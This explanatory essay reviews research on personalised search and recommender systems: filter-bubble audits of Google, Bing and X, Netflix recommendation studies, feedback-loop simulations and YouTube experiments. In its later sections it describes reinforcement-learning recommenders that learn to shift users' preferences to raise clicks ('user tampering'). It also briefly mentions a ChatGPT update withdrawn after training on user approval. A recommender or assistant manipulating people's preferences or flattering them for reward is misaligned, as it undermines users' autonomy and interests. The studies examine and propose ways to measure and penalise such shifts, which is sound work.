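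The example shows that two people's results can differ, but not why. One person may have searched from another city, or an hour later, after Google had updated its index. Their searches may have gone to data centres with slightly different copies of that index, or one of them may have been in an A/B test. One of them may also have looked up flights to Cairo five minutes earlier, which could have affected the results.

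### An audit of Google and Bing

Hannák and colleagues tried to separate personalisation from these other causes. They paid 200 people with Google accounts and 100 people with Bing accounts $2 each to let a web page run 80 searches from their browsers. For each search, the researchers' software ran the same query at the same moment from two new accounts with almost no history, and sent it to the same data centre. The two new accounts were alike, so any difference between their results had to be noise. The researchers then compared each real person's results with those of the new accounts, and counted only the difference beyond this noise as personalisation.

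By this measure, personalisation changed 11.7 per cent of results on Google and 15.8 per cent on Bing. Results near the top of the page changed least. On Google, the most personalised queries included the names of shops, such as "gap" and "home depot", and a few political ones, such as "human rights". On Bing they included "job creation" and "tax cuts". The researchers looked through Google's most personalised results by hand and found that most differences were local, such as links to different branches of a shop.

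Factual and medical queries were among the least personalised on both search engines, and "what is lupus" was near the bottom of Google's list. If searches for multiple sclerosis worked the same way, the woman who looked it up for her friend would have seen much the same page as anyone else, including the headline about a tingling hand.

Real people differ in many ways at once, so Hannák and colleagues also created accounts that differed in only one respect, along with a duplicate account to measure noise. Each account ran 120 queries a day for 30 days. Browser, operating system, and the age and sex on the account's profile made no measurable difference. Searching from a different American state typically changed about one result on the page. Logging in also changed the results, although on Google it changed only their order.

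The researchers then used 20 accounts on each search engine to imitate members of different demographic groups, such as people earning more than $150,000 a year. Every day, before running the standard queries, these accounts made 100 searches for websites popular with their group. After a month, their results were still almost identical to those of an account with no history. Clicking on the websites made no difference, and on Google, visiting 250 pages a day on sites of this kind didn't either.

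These histories may have been too varied for the search engines to learn from, so the researchers also tried a much simpler one. Ten accounts on each engine searched for news 24 times a day, and each account always clicked on the same news site, such as Fox News, if it appeared in the top ten. After a month and about 720 searches per account, the site's average position had barely changed.

Very recent searches did affect Google's results. Someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, got results about the chain's shops in Hawaii as well as Boston. Hannák and colleagues call this carry-over. To measure it, they ran two different searches in a row in one browser and only the second search in another, and varied the gap between the two searches. When the gap was less than ten minutes, the two browsers shared about seven in ten results for the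 second search. After ten minutes the effect disappeared. Bing showed no carry-over.

To keep carry-over out of their other tests, the researchers waited 11 minutes between searches, so their figure of 11.7 per cent excludes the largest effect of past searches that they found. Carry-over could also produce something like Pariser's example without any lasting profile. If someone had been looking up hotels in Cairo, a search for "Tahrir Square" a few minutes later might well have returned travel agencies.

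The audit can't rule out an effect from longer or more realistic histories. Many of the searches in the accounts' histories were just the names of websites, such as "amazon", which reveal little about a person's interests. Thirty days is also much less than the 180 days of signed-out history that Google kept from 2009. Hannák and colleagues acknowledge that their method can detect personalisation but can't prove its absence. They collected the data in autumn 2012 and spring 2013, and they warn that search companies change their methods constantly. More than 13 years later, the percentages are mainly useful for checking claims made at the time.

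The check contradicted Pariser's claim about news. Political queries were the most personalised category overall, but when Google or Bing included a box of news stories in the results, every account nearly always saw the same stories.

### What people saw and what they chose

Even a small amount of personalisation could matter if it consistently gave Democrats and Republicans different news. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) examined this during the 2018 and 2020 American elections. It combined surveys of participants' politics with records of the results Google showed them in everyday use and the ones they clicked.

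In both years, the news sites people chose matched their politics more closely than the sites in their search results did. They also chose unreliable sites more often than Google showed them. Both patterns held for their clicks on Google and for their browsing as a whole.

Differences in what partisans saw on Google were small and inconsistent, and people's queries and demographics accounted for some of them. In 2018, for example, strong Republicans saw more unreliable news than independents, but this difference did not hold up once the analysis adjusted for age, other characteristics and the wording of their queries. Differences in what they clicked were more robust. Even after the same adjustments, strong Republicans clicked on more right-leaning news than independents, by 0.10 on the study's scale in 2018 and 0.08 in 2020. Strong Democrats clicked on more left-leaning news, by 0.10 in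 2018 but only 0.03 in 2020.

So a lot of the sorting happened after Google had shown its results. The study doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because it never compared one person's results with and without their history. But people's clicks were more partisan than their results, which suggests that if Google had ranked news purely by predicted clicks, it would have shown them more partisan news, and their results would have looked more like the filter bubble that Pariser described.

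### Narrow queries

People also limit what they find by how they word a search. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) report 21 studies with nearly 10,000 participants. They argue that people's existing beliefs influence the words they type, and that search engines return results that fit those words closely. As a result, people change their minds less than they might have after a broader search.

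Suppose the woman's friend had noticed a tingling hand before his diagnosis. If he feared multiple sclerosis, he might have typed "tingling hand multiple sclerosis" and found many pages connecting the two. If he had typed "causes of tingling in the hand", he would also have read about trapped nerves. A search engine that knew nothing about him would return different results for the two searches, each relevant to what he typed.

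According to PsyPost's *Scientists show how you're unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble*, this can happen even when people aren't trying to confirm what they think. In two of the studies, Leung and Urminsky prompted people to correct for how narrow their searches were, with limited success. In two others, they built a search engine and a chatbot that gave broader results. They found that these could encourage people to update their beliefs.

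Leung told Biz New Orleans, in *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*, that participants found the broader results no less useful than results that confirmed their original queries. Leung also said that 84 per cent of users would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button, but interest is easy to express in a survey and is only weak evidence that people would press the button.

These studies show that a query can be a poor guide to what would serve the person, even though it is more deliberate than a click. A frightened man who asks only about multiple sclerosis may realise on reflection that he wanted to know what was wrong with his hand. Deleting his search history wouldn't fix this, because the problem is in the query he has just typed.

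### Do people miss relevant pages?

Lai and Luczak-Roesch (2019), in *You can't see what you can't see*, concluded that people may miss up to 20 per cent of relevant information because of personalised search, a much greater loss than the audit of Google and Bing might suggest. Their participants were 30 public officials in New Zealand, who each made two searches of the kind they made at work, one they had made before and one that was new to them.

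The researchers compared three sets of Google results for each query. The official searched on their own work computer, which gave personalised results. The researchers ran the same query on Google from a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with no search history. They also ran it on Startpage, a service that passes on Google's results without identifying the user, through Tor, a browser that hides where a search comes from. The officials then rated the top ten results from each search as relevant, maybe relevant or not relevant. A relevant page counted as missed if it appeared in an unpersonalised list but not in the personalised one.

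This method makes it hard to attribute all the missing pages to personalisation. Hannák and colleagues ran every search from two identical accounts to find out how much results varied by chance, but Lai and Luczak-Roesch did not. Tor also disguises the user's location, so some of the pages that Startpage found may have been missing from the official's list because Google knew that the official was in New Zealand. The Startpage results were very unlike the other two sets. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, their similarity to either set never reached 0.4, whereas the results from the work computer and the virtual machine scored almost 0.8 against each other when the comparison gave lower-ranked results more weight.

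The ratings were unreliable too. When the same page appeared in two of an official's lists, the official rated it differently between 15.7 and 19.7 per cent of the time. On a second look, the officials might therefore have decided that some of the "relevant" pages missing from the personalised list were not relevant.

Any page of ten results also leaves something out, so a fair comparison would count what the personalised list gained as well as what it lost. For searches they had made before, officials judged an average of 2.6 personalised results irrelevant, compared with 2.9 from the virtual machine and 3.8 from Startpage. With only 30 people and widely varying ratings, those differences could be due to chance, but they are no evidence that personalisation made the page worse overall. The study is better evidence that officials relied heavily on one search engine, since most used Google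 daily as their first source and seldom compared its results with another engine's.

### What search history can add

Personalised ranking can help most with ambiguous queries such as "java", which could mean coffee, a programming language or an Indonesian island. In *Search Personalization Using Machine Learning*, Yoganarasimhan (2020) estimated how much a person's history improves the order of results. The study used a month of anonymised records from the Russian search engine Yandex, covering 5.7 million users and more than 64 million clicks.

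She trained a learning algorithm to reorder the first page of results using 293 measures, some describing results in general and others describing the individual's past searches and clicks. She then tested it on searches that weren't used in training, mainly measuring how far out of place the clicked results were. Personalisation reduced this error by 9.43 per cent and raised clicks on the top result by 3.5 per cent.

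The gain varied a good deal between people and queries:

| Group | Reduction in ranking error |
|---|---|
| All searches | 9.43% |
| Users with at least 50 past queries | more than 11% |
| Users with at least 100 past queries | 12.5% |
| Queries whose earlier clicks were at position six or lower on average | more than 22% |

Longer search histories helped, but raising the minimum from 50 queries to 100 added only about a percentage point. The type of query mattered more. Personalisation helped most with queries that had been returning poor results, and it helped more with queries like "java", where different people click on many different pages, than with navigational queries like "facebook".

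Yoganarasimhan found that behaviour in the current session contributed only 4 per cent of the improvement, so nearly all of it came from older history or other measures. This seems to conflict with Bennett and colleagues' study of Bing, in which recent searches accounted for half the gain by the fifth query of a session. The difference may be partly because the Yandex records hid the query words and page addresses. Her algorithm could not have detected, for example, that someone who had just searched for a disease was now searching for its symptoms.

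These estimates come from old records, and Yoganarasimhan cautions that she didn't test the new ranking on live users, who might respond better or worse than estimated. Like Bennett and colleagues, she judged rankings by clicks, so a click on an alarming headline would count as a success.

If history can improve rankings this much, it is odd that Hannák and colleagues found almost no effect from it on Google or Bing. Their choice of queries may explain some of the difference. Most came from Google's list of the most popular searches of 2011, and search engines have plenty of evidence about which results work for popular searches. Yoganarasimhan found the largest gains where the existing results were poor. History could therefore matter a great deal for a minority of searches with poor results and hardly show up in an audit of popular ones. But the studies used different search engines and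 different measures, so this is only a guess.

For web search, the evidence supports a smaller worry than Pariser's. In these studies, people's results depended much more on what they typed and where they were than on a long-term profile, and people filtered the news further by what they clicked. Older search history probably does help with ambiguous queries, but how much it benefited the people searching is unknown because the only gains measured at scale are in clicks.

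### An audit of X by AI agents

None of this shows that feeds, which have no query to limit what they show, are harmless. Feeds are also hard to audit. Researchers who recruit real users can't control what those users did before the study, and fake accounts usually follow a simple script that no real person would.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by having an AI model, GPT-4o, operate the fake accounts. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the American presidential election, to 28 November. Each account had one of 14 personas, with an age, home town, level of education and political outlook drawn from census and survey data. The model read each post and used the persona to decide whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

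Each account was scheduled to spend four sessions a day in X's ranked "For You" feed and four in the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. This let the researchers compare the two feeds for the same account. The table gives the share of posts of each kind, and the last two columns show how much more or less common each kind was in the ranked feed for left-leaning and right-leaning personas.

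| Kind of post | Following feed | For You feed | Change, left-leaning personas | Change, right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

A filter bubble would give each side more of its own politics. Only the results for right-leaning personas fit this description, since the ranked feed showed them more right-leaning posts and fewer left-leaning ones. It showed left-leaning personas more right-leaning posts and about the same number of left-leaning ones, and toxic posts became much more common for them. The small drops in toxic posts for right-leaning personas and in left-leaning posts for left-leaning personas could be chance. Morosini and colleagues think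 that X may have been promoting right-leaning posts to everyone, which wouldn't be personalisation.

They also had some accounts give a different age, use a name suggesting a different gender or connect from a different place, while otherwise behaving the same way. On average, this made little difference to their feeds on X. But among 252 comparisons for particular personas, 26 were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. The same change of age or place may have shifted the feed in opposite directions for different personas. The researchers call this analysis exploratory.

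The accounts were all new, and the audit ran in the weeks after a presidential election, an unusual time for a political feed. GPT-4o may also react to posts differently from the people it was imitating, particularly because its instructions nudged it to respond to at least one post in five. The comparison covers more than ranking, because the For You feed includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow. The audit measured only what the accounts saw, so evidence about whether people want such a feed has to come from people, as it did in Milli and colleagues' survey.

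### What Netflix gains from personalisation

Some of the best evidence on the benefits of personalised recommendations comes from Netflix, which can change what millions of people see. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much less people would watch if Netflix used simpler methods. This is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends titles it expects a person to like, so someone who watches a recommended thriller might have watched it anyway.

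Their model assumes that each day a viewer plays one title or nothing. A title's appeal is the dot product of two lists of numbers, one for the title and one worked out from what the viewer has watched, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The chance that the viewer plays it is

exp(appeal of the title) / (1 + sum of exp(appeal) over all titles)

where the 1 stands for watching nothing. To separate the bonus from people's existing tastes, the researchers relied on the random variation that Netflix builds into its recommendations in order to learn from it. They fitted the model to about two million American subscribers over 35 days in early 2025. They then checked it against an experiment that randomly made some categories of title more prominent. The model's predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did.

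The table shows the model's estimates for three replacements. Engagement here is the chance that someone watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, so it rises when a few titles take more of the total.

| Replacement for Netflix's recommendations | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
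| A simple version of the personalised method of about 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

Personalisation therefore increased viewing and spread it more widely across the catalogue than a list of hits would have. The estimates could be too high or too low. The researchers didn't tune the 2015 method, which may exaggerate the progress since then. They also assumed that people would trust worse recommendations as much as the present ones, which probably understates the losses.

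These losses are still modest for a service on which recommendations are supposed to account for about 80 per cent of viewing. That figure counts everything people play from a recommendation, including things they would have found anyway. Zielnicki and colleagues' estimates imply that if 1 in 1,000 average viewers would play a certain film on a given day without a recommendation, about 3 in 1,000 would play it with one. Among the viewers to whom Netflix actually recommends it, about 30 in 1,000 would play it. Roughly 15 of the extra 29 would have played it without any recommendation, because they already liked that sort of film. Another 12 or so come from Netflix's choosing people whom a recommendation is especially likely to sway, and the other 2 come from the effect that a recommendation has on an average viewer.

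### Better recommendations and better evenings

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied the effects of improving recommendations through an experiment among 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got each improvement as Netflix released it.

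The group with the improvements watched for 0.37 per cent longer in total, played 1.2 per cent more distinct titles, and watched something on 0.21 per cent more days. The increase in viewing days took two months and is about a twentieth of the gain that Zielnicki and colleagues attribute to the previous ten years.

Viewing shifted from the most popular 5 per cent of titles to the moderately popular ones below them. The less popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, because too few people watch those titles for the software to learn much about who would like them. In Besbes and colleagues' model, the greatest unmet value lay with rare fans of niche items. Such fans would be hardest to find for titles in this half of the catalogue, so improvements that raise engagement may well not help them.

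Aridor and colleagues also looked for signs that people liked what they watched. The group with the improvements watched 1.3 per cent more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter, and gave 0.57 per cent more thumbs-up ratings. But they also started more titles. The share of titles they watched for half an hour fell slightly, and so did the share they gave a thumbs up. The shares they watched for 15 or 45 minutes didn't measurably change.

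The researchers suggest that better recommendations led people to play a few extra titles, which lowered the average. This explanation is supported by people's tendency to like each additional title they play less than the one before. After trying to adjust for this tendency, the researchers couldn't tell whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse than the old ones. So people found more titles they liked, but there is no clear evidence that they enjoyed an hour of Netflix more.

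Neither Netflix study measures welfare. Economists often measure it by consumer surplus, the most someone would have paid for a thing minus what they did pay. This is hard on Netflix because subscribers pay nothing extra for each title, so their choices don't show how much any title is worth to them. A shop is a better place to try, since its customers weigh every item against a price. Zielnicki and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Donnelly and others at the online furniture shop Wayfair, but as evidence that personal recommendations increase consumption, which is again a measure of engagement.

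Zielnicki and colleagues think people who keep subscribing are probably better off, but they decline to say how much the recommendations benefit viewers, because the same rise in viewing could have different causes. A recommendation might save someone 20 minutes of looking for a good film, or keep them up later than they intended. All the researchers in both studies worked for Netflix or had been paid by it, so it is somewhat reassuring that they don't claim more.

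For feeds, the size and direction of the effect depend on the service. X's ranking made a political feed more toxic for some accounts than the chronological feed, while Netflix's ranking made viewing more varied than a list of popular titles would have. Netflix ranks about 7,000 titles it has already chosen to offer, whereas X ranks whatever people post. An audit of one is therefore weak evidence about the other, and neither is enough to determine how search history affects Google results.

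## Can a recommender change the preferences it predicts?

A recommender can probably change opinions about current events. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that seven weeks of X's ranked feed changed some of users' political views, although shorter experiments with video recommendations found almost no change. There is much less evidence that recommenders alter lasting tastes. The idea that a system could learn to change people because doing so increases its reward comes mostly from simulations, in which the programmers decided beforehand how people would respond.

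### A loop with two topics

In a feedback loop, the system ranks items using what it has learned, the person picks from what they see, the service logs the choice, and engineers retrain the system on the longer log. Each ranking depends partly on earlier ones because people can only click on items they see.

Suppose a man likes gardening and chess videos equally, and clicks on half of whatever he sees of each. After clicking on one of each, he clicks by chance on a second gardening video. The service shows him ten videos a round and divides them in proportion to the square of his clicks on each topic, which gives the leading topic more than its share, as most rankings do. The squares are four and one, so gardening gets eight of the ten places. On average he then clicks on four gardening videos and one chess video, and the service counts his clicks again to divide the next round.

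| Stage | Gardening clicks so far | Chess clicks so far | Gardening's share of the next ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chance click | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| After the chance click | 2 | 1 | 80% |
| After round 1 | 6 | 2 | 90% |
| After round 2 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 95% |
| After round 3 | 15.2 | 2.8 | 97% |

He now sees a chess video about once in three rounds, although he likes chess as much as ever. Without the squaring, the service would have divided the places in proportion to his clicks. Gardening would then have kept about two thirds of the places in every round, so its accidental early lead would have lasted but not grown.

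So far only the data have changed. The service could correct them by dividing his clicks on each topic by the number of videos it showed him on that topic, which gives 50 per cent for both. His habits would change if he started opening the site at lunch for gardening and stopped looking for chess, though he would still enjoy a game if a friend suggested one. His tastes would change if he came to like gardening more than chess wherever he came across them.

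His log could look much the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, the service could go back to showing him equal numbers of both. If only the data had changed, he would immediately click on both equally. If he had formed a habit, he would favour gardening for a while and then drift back. If he went on preferring gardening, said so when asked, and chose it elsewhere, his tastes would probably have changed.

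### When tastes stay fixed

A feedback loop can do damage without changing anyone's tastes. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Each user picked one item per round, based on how much they expected to like it and its place in the list. The same item counted about a sixth as much in tenth place as at the top.

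To measure how alike people's choices became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the system rated most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two people who had each watched ten videos, five of them the same, would score 5/15, or a third. The researchers then compared each pair's score with the score the same pair would have had if the system had based its recommendations on exactly what each user valued.

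Systems trained only once made users slightly more alike than their tastes justified, but users then recovered. When the systems were retrained every round on the growing log, every method except random recommendation made users too alike, and the excess kept growing without giving them any extra value. Users whose choices had moved closest to their neighbour's tended to get the least value.

The loop also makes such damage hard for engineers to notice. Testing a new recommender on a log collected under an old one favours recommenders that resemble the old one. For example, if a site has always promoted popular films, its log will overstate how much users want them. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data to account for the recommender's influence could raise the value users got and make them less alike.

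Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies create a similar loop on X, in which Democrats who argue with posts they dislike are shown more of them. If so, the mismatch between people's values and their feeds could keep growing without anyone's values changing.

### When interest feeds on itself

In other models, the person's interests change too. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a person who has an interest score for each item. A score of 0 means a 50 per cent chance of a click, and a score of 1 means a 73 per cent chance. In the basic case, clicking an item raises its score by a small amount, and seeing it without clicking lowers the score by the same amount.

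At a score of 1, rises are more common than falls, so the score increases by an average of 0.46 of a step each time the person sees the item. At −1, it falls by the same amount on average. Any departure from 0 therefore tends to grow. Jiang and colleagues prove that under conditions like these, interest in an item that the system keeps showing will eventually move towards plus or minus infinity. They also give a version of the result for scores that stay within limits.

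They use "echo chamber" for this reinforcement inside the person and "filter bubble" for the system's narrow selection. An echo chamber can form without a filter bubble, because even random recommendations slowly push interests to extremes. The recommender affects how fast this happens. In their simulations, a system that knew the person's interests exactly pushed them to extremes faster than systems that had to learn from clicks, so in this model better prediction makes the problem worse. Trying out random items usually slows the drift, but it can also speed it up by uncovering the items that change the person's interests most. The more dependable remedy is to keep adding new items and limit how often the system repeats any of them.

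All of this depends on the rule that clicking increases interest, but people also get bored. Jiang and colleagues drew each item's step at random between −0.01 and 0.01. When the step is negative, a click lowers interest, as when someone tires of a song. The model's arithmetic implies that interest in those items tends to return to 0, although the paper states that interest in every item moves to an extreme.

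### How a system could gain by changing people

None of these loops requires a system that takes the future into account. Some recommenders do, because engineers train them by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error that increases the total reward over a long series of actions. Such a system might recommend items that get fewer clicks now if they led to more clicks later, and one way to get more clicks later is to change the person's preferences.

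Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, say that a system can learn user tampering if its recommendations can affect a person's preferences and the changed preferences would bring it more reward. It exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. A system that can learn tampering may not exploit it, because it may never discover the opportunity during training.

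They tested the idea on simulated users who each received 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. One left-wing user clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the others. They added a rule that posts from the opposing side make users more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

Tampering could increase total clicks under this rule. Suppose eight right-wing posts are enough to raise the left-wing user's click rate on left-wing posts from 40 to 60 per cent. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average, while eight right-wing posts followed by 22 left-wing ones would get 0.8 + 13.2 = 14. A system that maximized only the next click would never show the first right-wing post, because it would have a 10 per cent chance of a click, compared with 40 per cent for a left-wing post. With only ten posts left, tampering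 would reduce the expected total from four clicks to two.

Roughly, the trained program spent most of the first quarter of the series testing what the user liked. It then showed left-wing users mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter and left-wing posts in the second half, and it swapped the two for right-wing users. It used the same strategy on users it had not been trained on, but not on the centrist, because the rule gave it no way to influence him. The program learned this strategy because trial and error favoured sequences that ended in more clicks, even though it had no model of anyone's opinions and no goal of persuading people.

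Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude strategy that chose the first ten posts at random and then recommended only from the source that had done best. It received about as much reward. They find this alarming because training repeatedly produced tampering even though a nearly harmless strategy was available at a similar reward. But the similar reward also means that tampering gained the program very little, so even a small penalty might have prevented it.

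For a real recommender to gain by changing people, several things have to be true:

- Recommendations must change people's preferences, by enough and predictably enough for the system to benefit.
- Some preferences must bring in more engagement than others, perhaps because more content exists to satisfy them or because people who hold them choose more consistently.
- The reward must cover a long enough period for later gains to repay the early losses.
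- The system must try enough different sequences, and keep enough of each person's record, to pick up the connection.
- Nothing must cancel the gain, such as people leaving during the stretch when they see things they dislike.

### Measuring the shift before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues note in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that YouTube, Meta and others have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations, with significant performance gains. This makes the assumption about long-term reward realistic. However, they say that nobody has yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

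They propose that engineers should forecast how a new recommender would shift preferences before releasing it, an idea from their earlier, shorter paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021). The engineers would train a neural network on past lists and choices to estimate what each person currently prefers and how those preferences tend to change. They would then simulate people using the new recommender and compare the resulting shifts with "natural" ones, meaning those that would occur under random recommendations.

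To test this, Carroll and colleagues simulated people so that they could see each person's preferences. They represented tastes as directions on a circle and started everyone near the same point. People whose tastes lay in two other regions chose more consistently. A recommender gains more from consistent people because it can predict what they will pick and fill the list with it. The simulated people also adjusted their tastes towards whatever they expected the system to offer.

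The table shows how well the items people chose suited their tastes at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | "Natural" tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Rewarded over the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
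| Rewarded over the long run, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run system scores best in the first column, the only one an engagement measure would capture. What people chose was worth about zero when judged by their original tastes. The system rewarded for the next choice also shifted people's preferences, though less, so making a recommender short-sighted doesn't fully solve the problem. The penalty worked well here but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, which a company might not consider a small loss.

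When the researchers replaced the true preferences with their network's estimates, the systems' ranking stayed the same. But the estimates overrated the unpenalised long-run system, giving it a total of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. An engineer could have used the estimates to choose between recommenders, but not to judge how much harm one would do.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation would benefit the recommender. Deciding which changes in preference are bad is also a value judgment that no forecast can settle. Someone who discovers opera through good recommendations, and loves it for the rest of her life, ends up with tastes far from both those she started with and those she would have developed under random recommendations. The penalty would count this change against the recommender. The researchers accept that their method will penalise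 some harmless systems, and they don't want a recommender that tries to keep people's preferences fixed.

### Tests with YouTube recommendations

Real services may not have the long memory that these loops assume. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) used more than 150 Google accounts run by software. Each bot first watched videos from a real person's history, for half as long as the person had. Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers, summed up the result by saying that someone who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they typically do on YouTube (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*).

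Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) add in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* that the recommendations quickly stopped reflecting an extremist history if the account switched to moderate videos. In the gardening example, this would be like a service that soon discards old clicks. The bots had no opinions to change, though, so using them could test only what YouTube offered.

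Liu and colleagues tested directly whether recommendations change people's opinions, in four experiments with 8,883 people. They built a site that looked like YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three experiments, people answered questions and came back a week later to watch. The site gave them a starting video and then four recommendations at a time, for up to five videos in total. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an even split. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

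The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on views about the policies, hostility towards the other party or trust in the media. The choice of starting video did affect moderates, so the videos could persuade some people. Liu and colleagues also cite research on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

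These results are evidence against the claim that recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people. They are weaker evidence about slower change, because people watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues ran a longer test using people's own feeds. They randomly assigned active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. According to Nature Asia, the 4,965 participants answered surveys before and after, and a browser extension recorded what appeared in their feeds.

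Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one led people to use X more and to move towards conservative positions on several current issues, including the war in Ukraine. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, quotes two of the estimates. Switching made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to think the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

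Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and because they kept following them, the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed. The man with the gardening videos could get stuck in a similar way if he had subscribed to a dozen gardening channels, since resetting the ranking would leave his subscriptions in place.

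The asymmetry may also explain why earlier experiments that switched off ranking on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. If a feed has already changed people, removing it for a few weeks may not change them back. This remains an inference, because the people who began on X's ranked feed were already using it before the experiment and had not been randomly assigned to it.

The experiment had no detectable effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

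This is good evidence that a ranking can change opinions, but it isn't evidence of user tampering. The ranked feed showed more conservative material, and people's opinions shifted the same way. Persuasive content can have that effect whether or not the shift helps the system meet its objective. A system that had learned to make people more predictable should have pushed different people in different directions, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's program did.

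### What short experiments can miss

A short experiment would miss a small effect that builds up. Even if Liu and colleagues had split all 8,883 people into two equal groups and compared them, chance alone would typically have produced a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, before any adjustment for people's earlier answers. A shift of 0.01 from one session would be too small to distinguish from chance. If a hundred sessions each added that amount, the total would be a full standard deviation, a very large shift. But each session's effect could also fade by the next morning, and the experiment's results would look the same. Liu, Baum and colleagues acknowledged practical limits to the effects that academic experiments can detect in an earlier draft of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023).

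Averages can also obscure large changes in a few people. If one viewer in 200 moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average would shift by 0.005 standard deviations. An experiment of this kind also cannot detect changes in what publishers produce, because both groups choose from the same supply of videos.

The simulations, by contrast, can run for thousands of rounds, but they can't show that people respond as the programmers assumed. Jiang and colleagues assumed that clicks strengthen interest, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing posts polarise people, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose how much their simulated user would get used to past items. Engineers can learn from these simulations how a harm would arise and what to look for, but not how often it occurs.

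The experiments on people also dealt with politics, and none of them varied recommendations drawn from a search history. They can't show whether a year of frightening health stories would make the woman who looked up multiple sclerosis more anxious, or would only lead to clicks that made her seem more anxious.

A service could test whether its recommender changes people's preferences by randomly assigning them to a recommender trained on long-run engagement or to one trained on the next click. After a year, it would show both groups the same varied mix of items, record what they chose and ask what they wanted more of. If the groups still differed after several weeks of the same mix, the recommenders had probably changed people's tastes and not just the data recorded about them. To tell whether tampering was responsible, the service would also have to check whether people had moved towards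 the tastes that produce the most engagement.

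## Do AI assistants that read search histories repeat the problem?

AI assistants that read search histories repeat the inference errors of earlier systems, and Google lists several that its assistant makes. They could also repeat the damage from optimisation, depending on which measure their makers use to improve them. The documented case in an assistant is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI believes that training on users' approval, along with other changes, contributed to the damage, and doesn't mention search history as a cause.

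### From search history to the whole account

In March 2025, Google gave its Gemini assistant an experimental mode that could use a person's Google search history. According to MacRumors' *Google Gemini Can Now Use Your Search History to Provide Personalized Responses*, people had to select the mode from a menu, and Gemini would use the history only when its reasoning model determined that it would help. One commenter objected that they generally searched for unfamiliar things and saw nothing personal in that.

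Personal Intelligence, which Google launched in January 2026, covers much more. A single tap connects Gemini to a person's Search, YouTube, Gmail and Photos data (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). When Woodward, a Google vice-president, needed tyres for his minivan, Gemini suggested one set for daily driving and another for all weathers, referring to family road trips it had found in his photos. It also took the van's number plate from another picture.

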